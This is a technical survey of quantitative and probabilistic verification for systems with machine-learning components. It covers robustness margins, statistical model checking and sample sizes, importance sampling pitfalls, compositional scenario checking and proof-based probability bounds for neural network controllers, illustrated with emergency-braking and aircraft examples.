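# Quantitative and probabilistic verification of systems with machine learning components

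## What the challenge asks for: a number instead of yes or no

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by a program, to check whether a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers use it routinely on integrated circuits, and software engineers have used it to find bugs in device drivers and other programs. The user supplies a model of the system, an environment model (a mathematical description of everything outside the system that the check takes into account), and a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The output is yes if the system meets the specification in that environment and no otherwise. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the specification, and some tools attach a proof to a yes.

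In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera films the road, a neural network classifies each picture as containing an obstacle or not, and a controller applies the brakes when a collision threatens. Braking changes the car's position and therefore the next picture, which in turn affects the braking, so engineers analyse the sensors, controller and vehicle together as a closed loop. The environment model covers the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the light. The specification might be that the car always stays more than 5 m from any obstacle. This requires no exact specification of the neural network, which would be hard to write because nobody has a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and Sadigh (2016) recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car in this way, without a separate exact specification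 for the network.

Even with a good specification, a yes-or-no answer is not very informative for vehicles in traffic. Someone who verifies a device driver typically lets the environment do anything that a few constraints permit, including things it will never do in practice, so that a yes covers every real case. In traffic, the same approach lets a pedestrian step out at any moment and the truck ahead stop dead at any moment. Some combination of these events always ends in a collision, so the answer is no whether the braking system is good or bad.

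Learned components also make some errors, even on inputs like those they were trained on. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) trained a small network to detect cows on a simulated road, and it classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly. "The network never misses a cow" is therefore not a realistic specification for it. Designers of learning systems also often state their goals as costs or rewards, and some of these goals must be traded off against others. For example, a designer who wants to limit needless braking wants to know how often it will happen.

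The challenge therefore calls for quantitative verification, which produces a number such as a probability, a margin or a cost, instead of the yes or no produced by the older Boolean verification.

### Probabilities and open choices

The simplest probabilistic model is the Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the car gets three camera frames between when an obstacle appears and the last moment braking helps, and that the network misses the obstacle in each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the other frames. The chain then ends in a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The satisfaction probability, the probability that a random run meets the specification, is 0.999.

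A Markov decision process adds choices to which the model assigns no probability. For example, the vehicle ahead may hold its speed, which leaves the three frames, or brake hard, which leaves only two. The collision probability is 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A policy is a rule that settles all such choices. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) lists the standard queries, which return the smallest and largest probability or expected reward over all policies. In this example, the worst case is a 1% chance of a collision, whereas a model with only open choices and no probabilities would show only that a collision is possible.

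Quantitative verification predates 2016. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the first algorithms to the 1980s and describe uses including an airbag system, pacemakers and the Bluetooth protocol. The Bluetooth models had more than ten billion states. An analyst can write down the states of most of these systems from their design, but a network that classifies camera pictures comes with no such list.

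In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose using probabilities where someone can specify or estimate them reliably, and open choices everywhere else. They add that a probability learned from data is uncertain, and that the model should include this uncertainty.

### How the request changed between 2016 and 2022

The request is brief in the first version, dated 26 June 2016. Quantitative requirements get one sentence, at the end of a passage on whether verification engines can scale to industrial designs. Later, Seshia and Sadigh write that the field should move from Boolean answers to "problems with quantitative solutions", for two reasons: probabilistic models, and specifications that set a cost function to minimise.

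By the October 2017 revision, the remark has become a named challenge, "Quantitative Verification", which calls for an output that is "not just YES/NO but a numeric value". The revision adds that the same techniques could also produce training and test data for learned components. The 2022 version pairs the challenge with a remedy called "quantitative semantic analysis". It places quantitative verification under computational engines, the fourth of its five challenge areas. The others are environment modelling, formal specification, the modelling of learning systems, and design methods that make a system correct by construction.

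Most of what is new in 2022 comes from the word "semantic". A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million values between 0 and 255, so there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static. A few variables describe what matters to the car, such as the obstacle's position and the brightness of the scene. These variables span the semantic feature space, and a renderer turns any point in it into a picture for the network. Dreossi and colleagues used three variables: the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.

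An engineer can write down a probability distribution over such a space. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) presents Scenic, a programming language for this purpose. A short Scenic program defines a random scene, such as one with a badly parked car. The 2022 request is to extend probabilistic verification from Markov chains and Markov decision processes to programs of this kind. For the braking car, the question becomes how likely the car is to keep its distance in a scene drawn from the program.

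The 2022 text argues against expecting a general algorithm for that. A car is a hybrid system, which combines discrete switches (brakes on, brakes off) with continuous quantities such as speed. Even for linear hybrid systems, a comparatively simple class, it is undecidable whether the system can reach a given state, meaning that no program can answer that question correctly for every system in the class. Cars with neural networks are more complicated. According to the text, verification in general is therefore also undecidable, for both Boolean and quantitative specifications.

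The proof behind this is older. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied machines whose continuous variables change at rates within fixed intervals, like a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second in the other. They gave an algorithm that works if the machine never compares two variables that follow different rates and resets a variable whenever its rate interval changes. If either restriction is dropped, the question becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever halts. Adding one stopwatch to a machine with ordinary clocks is enough to make it that hard. A braking car violates the second restriction because its speed starts to fall when the brakes engage but is not reset.

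The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every system, but a proof about one particular model of one car is still possible, and the work on proved probability bounds relies on such proofs. Seshia and Sadigh conclude that researchers must either find tractable but realistic classes of problem or accept methods that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

### Margin, probability and cost

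One such number is the robustness value of a single run, which is the margin by which the run meets the specification or, if negative, violates it. Engineers compute it from a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. A formula combines conditions such as "distance greater than 5" using "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually". For a condition of this form, the robustness value is the quantity minus the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

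For "always stay more than 5 m away" this gives

robustness value = minimum over time of (distance − 5).

If a run has distances of 20, 12, 7 and 9 m, the differences are 15, 7, 2 and 4, and the robustness value is the smallest of these, +2. Distances of 20, 8 and 4 m give 15, 3 and −1, so the value is −1 and the run violates the specification, however much room the car had before. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the same rules for thresholds, "and", "or" and "not". *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) mentions another kind of margin, which measures how long before a deadline the required event occurs.

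The satisfaction probability is defined over all random runs of the system together with its environment model. According to *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic* (2022), one run's margin is a poor guide to this probability, particularly when outside disturbances vary from run to run. Expected cost is the average over runs of a quantity that accumulates during each run, such as energy used or the number of needless brakings, and it need not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

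Average margin and the frequency of meeting the specification can rank two designs in opposite orders. A car that clears the 5 m limit by 6 m in nine runs out of ten and breaks it by 1 m in the tenth has an average margin of 5.3 m and meets the specification 90% of the time. A second car that clears the limit by 0.5 m in every run has an average margin of only 0.5 m but meets the specification every time.

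Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, found such a reversal in a driving simulator. They ran neural lane-keeping controllers 1,000 times each through a double left turn. The specification required the car to stay within 2.25 m of its path. By their statistical bound, the average margin was at least 0.375 m for a controller that had learned a safety boundary from expert driving, and at least 0.248 m for one that had learned to imitate the expert. Yet the first met the specification in 86.3% of runs and the second in 97.5%. The ranges for the two averages overlap, so the order of the margins is less certain than the difference in how often the controllers met the specification. Lindemann and colleagues preferred the imitator because the other controller had a long tail of bad runs. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022),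 in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out more generally that average performance can mislead where safety depends on the worst cases.

### Falsification: searching for the smallest margin

Unlike a plain yes or no, the robustness value can guide a search for a run that violates the specification. This search, called falsification, usually minimises the robustness value over starting conditions and inputs. Any run with a value below zero is a counterexample.

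Dreossi and colleagues applied this to emergency braking in 2017. Their simulated car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away, and the specification required the distance between them to stay above zero. Radar covered the last 30 m; beyond that the car relied on a camera and an image classifier. They first simulated the car with a classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. The classifier's mistakes can affect safety only for starting conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second, so they concentrated the search there.

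Next they sampled 1,000 points of the semantic feature space and found that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss a car in the middle of the road. With a dim picture of such a car, the robustness value was −24.60 for a start at 25 mph and 40 m, −23.86 for 27 mph and 45 m, and −24.38 for 31 mph and 56 m. Moving the obstacle to one side in the picture raised the last two values to 9.09 and 12.41. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car at 4.88 m, but this did not change the outcome because the system was already relying on radar at that distance.

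Three other candidates were safe, with values of 9.93, 7.40 and 7.67. These positive values show only that those three simulated runs were safe. One of them started at 25 mph and 45 m, only 5 m further back than the start that gave −24.60, so a comfortable margin at one start is weak evidence that nearby starts are safe. If a search ends with a positive minimum, the system may be safe or the search may have missed an unsafe run. Dreossi and colleagues write that, for models like theirs, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

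Seshia reports 1,294 simulations of a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, of which 2% violated the safety specification. That 2% is not the probability that the car would fail, because the tool searched for scenes that cause failures. Estimating the probability requires drawing the runs at random from a stated distribution, which is the starting point of statistical model checking.

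## Estimating the probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking estimates a satisfaction probability from simulated runs. For the braking car, an analyst draws a random scene from the environment model, simulates the car in it up to the time horizon, and checks whether the run met the specification. The estimate is the fraction of N independent runs that met the specification. A statistical formula then gives an interval around the estimate, at a confidence level the analyst picks in advance. If many analysts repeated the procedure on fresh runs at 95% confidence, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

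*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) credits statistical model checking to papers by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues, who wanted to check models with too many states for exhaustive analysis. In 2004 Sen, Viswanathan and Agha applied the method to black-box systems, whose inner workings the analyst cannot see. The method suits neural networks because the simulator only has to run the network, and nobody has to describe it mathematically.

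### How many runs it takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in either direction and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For ±0.01 at 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. For ±0.001 the formula gives about 1.84 million, because ten times the precision costs a hundred times the runs. Neither the number of states nor the size of the network appears in the formula, which is the main attraction of sampling.

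Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same ±0.01. For a fixed number of runs, it gives a much narrower interval when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

Often the analyst only wants to show that failures are rarer than some limit p. If the true failure rate were p or higher, N runs would all succeed with probability at most (1 − p)^N. This bound falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. So 299 runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million such runs.

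*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses this idea to train neural controllers for simulated walking robots. The method tests each trained controller on random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set and trains again, until a test finds no failure. This gives 99% confidence that the final controller violates the specification in at most 1% of scenarios. Of 25 ready-made controllers from a public collection, 19 failed the safety part of the test.

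They also write that their humanoid robot never falls, which is more than the certificate supports. Their proof applies the 99% confidence to the test that the controller finally passes, but each round of retraining gives an inadequate controller another chance to pass by luck. Over many rounds, the confidence can therefore drop below 99% unless the tests become stricter.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

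Sometimes an analyst only needs to know whether the satisfaction probability is above a threshold, and a clearly good or clearly bad system should not need thousands of runs. Younes and Simmons used Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, in which the analyst checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to stop. For a threshold of 0.99, the analyst might pick 0.995 and 0.985 as values on either side, and track how many times more likely the results so far would be under 0.995 than under 0.985. Each safe run multiplies this ratio by 0.995/0.985, or about 1.01, and each failure divides it by 3. The analyst accepts the system when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20, which keeps each kind of error to at most 5%.

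A system that never fails passes after 297 runs, and each failure adds about 109 safe runs to the number needed to pass. The test rejects a system that fails three times within the first 32 runs. If the true probability lies between 0.985 and 0.995, a range called the indifference region, the test may give either answer. Narrowing this region takes more runs.

Budde and colleagues explain that it is unsound to recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, because the width of the interval depends on the same data as the estimate. If the first runs happen to contain no failures, the interval is narrow and the estimate too high, and the procedure stops. Among the tools they surveyed, ten sampled until they reached a requested precision, and only two of those used a sound method.

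Textbook confidence intervals for an expected reward can be unreliable when large rewards are rare. Budde and colleagues tested a chain in which a large reward occurs about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most samples did not include the reward. Sound methods are available if the analyst knows an upper limit on the total reward from a single run. Without such a limit, no sampling method can guarantee the stated confidence for every system.

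### Rare failures and importance sampling

If a car fails once in a million runs, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 400 failures and therefore about 400 million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. To correct for this, it weights each failure by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

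Suppose fog occurs in one run in 1,000, and the car crashes in 10% of foggy runs and never otherwise. The true crash probability is 0.0001, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain about one crash. If the analyst puts fog in half the runs, 10,000 runs contain about 500 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001, which is correct and far more stable than an estimate from ordinary runs.

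The estimate can be far too low if the system can fail in a way the analyst does not know about. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a system with a single random input, drawn from the standard normal distribution, that fails when the input is far enough from zero on either side. The analyst knows only about the failures on the right and centres the sampling there. Suppose the system fails above 4 and below −3. The true failure probability is then about 0.00138, but samples centred on 4 practically never reach −3, so the estimate settles near 0.00003, more than 40 times too low. The paper also proves that the error computed from the samples will usually look reasonable, so the analyst is unlikely to notice the problem from it.

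This problem is not limited to badly chosen examples. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the usual convergence check, which estimates the variance from the same samples, is very likely to report convergence by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on how hard the problem is.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for when the estimate can be trusted in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As failures become rarer, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a typical real failure becomes negligible compared with N × p, where N is the number of runs and p is the failure probability. With ordinary sampling every weight is 1, so the condition just requires many expected failures. In the example above, an input of −3 has a weight of about 485 million, far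 larger than N × p, which is about 1,400 for a million runs. Checking the condition requires knowing what typical failures look like, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure probability instead. They train a classifier to find a region of inputs that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. This works if moving an input further in its dangerous direction never turns a failure into a safe run. That is a strong assumption for a car whose failures depend on which images a network misreads.

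### Joining short road scenarios into long ones

Long runs are slow to simulate, and a new route normally needs new runs. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, October 2026), from Seshia's group at Berkeley, describes a way to reuse runs by simulating short pieces of road separately and calculating the result for routes made from them. The group tested the neural driving controller that comes with MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on four primitive scenarios: a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve.

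They combined these into seven composite routes and checked four specifications on each. The first allowed at most one near-stop, and the second allowed at most three consecutive steps at very low speed. The third required the car to go fast, then slow, then fast again at some point, and the fourth required it to hold a large steering angle for three consecutive steps. None of the specifications concerns collisions, and nobody trained the controller to meet them, so the results are evidence about the method, not about the car's safety.

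The calculation has to account for what happened earlier on the route. For the near-stop rule, a small automaton tracks whether the car has had no near-stops, one, or more than one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of runs have no near-stop on the straight road and 15% have one, while at the intersection 70% have none and 25% have one. The whole route then meets the specification with probability 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.865.

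This sum can be wrong because cars' speed and position on entering the intersection depend on the preceding road and may differ from those assumed in the separate simulations. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, giving more weight to intersection runs that start in states where runs on the preceding road tend to end. They estimate the distributions of these start and end states with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed state and adds the curves up. If one of several pieces of the route is chosen at random, they average the results over those pieces, and if the order of the pieces is random, they average over the orders. The method assumes that the controller reacts only to the present state.

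The accuracy check compared estimates made by joining results from 1,000 runs of each primitive with estimates from 1,000 complete runs of each composite route. The table gives the joined estimate minus the complete-run estimate, with S for straight, X for intersection, O for roundabout and C for curve.

| Route | At most one near-stop | No long slow spell | Fast, slow, fast | Sustained steering |
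|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, X | +0.006 | +0.032 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| S, X, S | +0.070 | +0.038 | −0.041 | −0.080 |
| S, O, C | +0.062 | +0.043 | +0.021 | +0.033 |
| C, S, X, S | +0.078 | +0.054 | −0.053 | −0.057 |
| C, X, S, X, C | +0.030 | 0.000 | +0.043 | +0.031 |
| S, then one of C, X, O | −0.026 | −0.022 | +0.029 | −0.017 |
| S, then C, X, O in random order | −0.014 | −0.021 | −0.015 | +0.116 |

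For 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's formula gives an error of about ±0.043 at 95% confidence. Twenty of the 28 gaps are no larger than that, so they are little evidence for or against the method. The largest gap, +0.116, is between a joined estimate of 0.426 and 0.310 from the complete runs, and is too big to be noise. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to poor overlap between the states in which simulations of one piece of road end and those in which simulations of the next begin. Importance sampling has the same weakness when the failures are unknown.

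For the two prohibitions, nine of the ten joined estimates on the five fixed routes are too high, so the controller looks better than it did in complete runs. The ten estimates are not independent, because they all use the same pool of runs, but overestimates are more worrying than underestimates in a safety check.

In a second experiment, both methods ran for 15 minutes, and the compositional method produced 14.6 times more runs on average. Its estimates differed from its own earlier 1,000-run results by a mean of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for the other method. Because each method was compared with its own results, these deviations measure how fast the estimates settle and would not reveal a constant bias.

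Much of the advantage came from routes with random pieces, where 15 minutes sometimes produced only 20 complete runs. Even an hour produced 76 runs for the random-order route, and the estimate for the fast-slow-fast specification was still off by 0.188. That error is about three and a half times the typical error for 76 random runs, so the small sample may not fully explain it.

The compositional method used four times the computation, however, because each of the four primitives had its own 15-minute budget. When Pomalapally and colleagues divided a single 15-minute budget among the primitives, the two methods had nearly equal mean deviations, 0.038 and 0.039. The benefit therefore comes from running the primitives in parallel and reusing the same runs for all seven routes.

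The joined estimates come without a confidence interval. Hoeffding's formula cannot be used to compute one, because it applies to averages of independent results with known bounds, and here the weights are themselves estimated from data. Kernel density estimation is only guaranteed to become accurate as the number of runs grows without limit, and its errors carry over from each piece of road to the next. A valid interval would need bounds on the weights and on the error of the estimated distributions. Until these are available, the method is useful for quick feedback during development, but the final figure should come from complete runs.

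### Combining tests with proofs

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) keeps a stated confidence when it combines results. It divides a system into components and gives each one a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. For a radar, the contract might be that the measured distance is within 0.1 m of the truth if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide. An engineer can support a contract with simulated runs or with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, or can assume it, for example on the manufacturer's word. The tool combines the contracts into an assurance case, a structured argument that lists the evidence behind each claim.

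If simulations indicate that one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, then both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound allows for the worst case, in which the two contracts never fail in the same run. If the evidence for the two contracts is independent, the confidence in this bound is the product of their confidence levels. The tool uses Clopper–Pearson intervals and fixes the number of runs in advance, which avoids unsound stopping rules.

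The main example in Vin and colleagues' work is an emergency braking system that must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. The system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assume that the radar is accurate behind wide cars and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, and they prove this in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, so the testing time can be spent on the other 65%.

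After eight hours, the lower limit for accurate perception was 95.59%. Combined with an assumed 99% for the brakes, this gives 94.59% for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence. Testing perception over all scenes, without the proof, gave 91.55%. Vin and colleagues report that their method exceeded that figure within 15 minutes.

More efficient testing explains only part of the gain. Perception failed in 6.1% of the runs in the test without the proof, but in only 3.6% of the runs that the combined method counted. If the simulated sensors met their guarantees, these rates should differ only by sampling error, but the difference is too large for that. Perhaps the sensors did not always meet their guarantees, or the two tests differed in some other way.

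The second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, does not have this problem because no run failed. Testing alone produced 1,752 successful runs in eight hours, which gives a lower limit of 99.61% on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence under the zero-failure rule. With proofs and assumptions covering 53% of the scenes, the count rose to 3,718 and the limit to 99.81%. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, whereas Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs, so only the assumed contracts and the simulator have to be trusted.

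### Choices without a probability

Simulating a run requires a probability for every choice, but a Markov decision process leaves some choices without one. In the earlier example, the chance of a collision was 0.001 if the vehicle ahead held its speed and 0.01 if it braked hard. Many statistical model checkers pick among such options with equal probability, without warning the user. Here that would give 0.0055, which is below the worst case of 0.01 and isn't based on how often drivers brake hard.

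One remedy is to sample the policies too. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) represents each policy, or strategy, by a 32-bit number. Whenever a run reaches a state with open choices, the simulator feeds this number and the state into a hash function, whose output determines the choice. A policy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the computer doesn't have to store a table of states. The analyst tries many policies, estimates the result for each, and raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them hold simultaneously at the stated confidence.

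D'Argenio and colleagues used this to find good trade-offs between several goals, including in models too large for exhaustive tools. On a treasure-hunting problem with 26.1 million states, the exhaustive tool ran out of time after an hour. Sampling took 2.5 to 28 seconds, and its results were within a factor of 1.7 to 3.1 of the known optimum. On another problem with 40.6 million states, sampling was about as fast but missed the optimum by a factor of at least 43.

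For safety, the guarantee is less useful because it bounds the worst case only from below. If some sampled policy leads to a collision in at least 1% of runs, the worst case is at least that bad, but a worse policy may exist that nobody sampled. Two options in each of 33 states already allow more than 8 billion policies, and D'Argenio and colleagues tried fewer than 10,000 in each experiment. They point out that sampling alone cannot give an upper bound on the worst case in finite time, because that would require knowing the probability of sampling the worst policy.

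## Bounding the probability by proof

A sound bound is a proven limit on a probability, so it is certain to hold for the model. An interval estimated from sampled runs always has some chance of being wrong, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

The simplest case is a single network that runs once. Its inputs follow a known distribution, perhaps because of random sensor noise, and the specification divides its outputs into safe and unsafe. The task is to prove a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the probability of a safe output. The same kind of proof can show whether a network meets a fairness criterion. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives the example of a hiring network that must accept disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others.

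### Dividing the inputs into boxes

The usual method is branch and bound. A program divides the input space into boxes, each of which sets a range for every input. For each box, it tries to prove that all the outputs are safe or that all are unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound, L, on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound, U. The remaining boxes, whose total probability is U − L, are undecided, so the program splits them and tries again.

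Suppose a network has one input, which follows the standard normal distribution, and its output is unsafe whenever the input exceeds 1.5. After a few splits, the program might have proved that inputs up to 1 are safe and inputs from 2 upwards are unsafe. These ranges have probabilities of 0.841 and 0.023, so the probability of a safe output lies in [0.841, 0.977]. If further splits move the two limits to 1.4 and 1.6, the interval shrinks to [0.919, 0.945], which contains the true value of 0.933.

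To prove a box safe, the program carries the input ranges through the network layer by layer. The resulting output range contains every possible output but is often too wide. Suppose an input between 0 and 1 reaches two neurons that both pass it on unchanged, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two values as unrelated. For an input between 0 and 0.5, the range is only −0.5 to 0.5, which is why smaller boxes are easier to decide. CROWN, a widely used method, loses less precision by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of ranges.

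Where the program cuts each box also matters. The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) always splits the undecided box with the highest probability. It runs the network on random inputs from that box, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and uses them to place the cuts along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN then tries to prove each new box safe or unsafe. The random inputs only affect where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample can make the final interval wider but not wrong.

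### Results for aircraft and rocket controllers

Li and colleagues tested nine networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 neurons, and the specification forbids the advice "clear of conflict". Their method left a probability of 0.015 to 0.076 undecided after at most six and a half minutes on a graphics card. For the network with the tightest bounds, the probability of being safe lies between 0.985 and 1. An earlier tool, ProbStar, left 0.046 to 0.120 undecided on the same networks. A basic version of branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, ran for two hours on each network without finishing.

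Sampling would be faster here. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 random inputs give an interval 0.02 wide at 95% confidence, and a computer can run a network this small on that many inputs in about a second. Eight of the nine proved intervals are wider than 0.02, but they are certain to contain the true probability.

The other test used a controller for landing a rocket, with 9 inputs but only 100 neurons. When the rocket tilts too far, the network must turn the engine or fire a side thruster in the right direction. The undecided probability, which is the width of the interval, ranged from 0.079 to 0.65. At the high end, the interval is too wide to be of much use to an engineer.

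The larger number of inputs is only part of the reason. Li and colleagues stopped splitting a box once its probability fell below 0.00001 for the aircraft networks, but below 0.001 for the rocket. The undecided probability of 0.65 is therefore spread over at least 650 boxes that the program could have split further. The rocket run took only about half a minute with parallel computing.

### Why more inputs make the problem harder

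Cutting the range of each input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and a billion for nine. For a camera picture with 1.8 million values, the number of boxes would be 1 followed by 1.8 million zeros. Well-placed cuts reduce the number, because only boxes on the boundary between safe and unsafe need more splitting. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes in their method still grows this way in the worst case.

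Complexity theory suggests that every exact method will be slow on some networks. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that deciding whether a network has any unsafe input is NP-complete, or as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Computing a probability requires counting the unsafe inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that this is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula.

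The proof translates a formula into a network that has one unsafe input for each solution. A formula with 20 true-or-false variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments. If three of them are solutions and all assignments are equally likely, the network fails with probability 3/1,048,576. Multiplying the exact probability by the number of assignments gives the number of solutions, and all known methods for counting solutions take exponential time in the worst case.

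Sampling avoids this obstacle by accepting some error and a confidence level below 100%. The result also does not determine which problems can be solved in practice, as Boetius and colleagues point out. Their branch-and-bound tool, PV, solved a set of ACAS Xu problems in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound tool.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem by neuron instead of cutting up the input space. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output 0 if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. BaB-prob picks a neuron and considers these two cases separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so once the program has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the whole network is linear and the program no longer has to approximate it. The number of splits depends on how many neurons can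 receive input of either sign, so it can be manageable even for an image with thousands of inputs.

Wang and Tsiotras added small random noise to an input and asked whether the network still gives the right answer with probability at least 0.95. The table shows how many of these problems each method settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob, each row shows the better result from two versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting inputs (PV) | Splitting neurons (BaB-prob) |
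|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting neurons works much better when there are many inputs, but worse when there are only five. These results are not strictly sound, because computing the exact probability of each case was too slow. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated it by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Each result also covers only noisy versions of one input, not the new scenes a car constantly encounters.

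All these methods require the exact input distribution. The method in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) requires only limits on how each input is distributed and on how the inputs depend on each other. Its proven bounds hold for every distribution within those limits.

### Turning a controller into a Markov decision process

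*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, an algorithm that computes upper bounds on the failure probability of a whole closed loop, in which the network acts at every step. MOSAIC replaces the system's infinitely many states with a finite Markov decision process in which each state is a box of the original states.

For the braking car, one box might contain all distances from 20 to 25 m and all speeds from 10 to 12 m/s. The network brakes in only part of this box, so the program uses branch and bound to cut it into pieces within which the network's action doesn't change. Each piece becomes an open choice in the Markov decision process. If the car does not brake for 0.1 seconds, it travels between 1 and 1.2 m, so the next box covers distances from 18.8 to 24 m. The real car is always in one of the pieces, and the highest failure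 probability over all policies accounts for every piece, so the real failure probability cannot exceed it.

This bound can be much too high, because the boxes also contain states that the car cannot reach. The new box includes a car at 18.8 m with a speed of 10 m/s, but a car that slow would still be at least 19 m away. These errors grow with every step, and keeping them small requires more and smaller boxes.

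Bacci and Parker tested controllers with three layers of 64 neurons that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Each action had a 20% chance of being repeated by mistake. They obtained bounds for seven time steps, which would cover 0.7 seconds for a car that adjusts its brakes ten times a second. The controllers had trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The analysis used about 225,000 states and took 50 minutes for the pendulum, and used about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes for the cart.

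According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Bacci and Parker extended the approach in 2022 to controllers that choose their actions at random. The 2024 paper's own method has no limit on the number of steps, but it starts from a Markov decision process of the system and queries the trained network to find what it does in each state.

### Certificates that cover unlimited time

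A different kind of proof needs no finite model. It uses a certificate, which here is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1000 in every unsafe state.
- From every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

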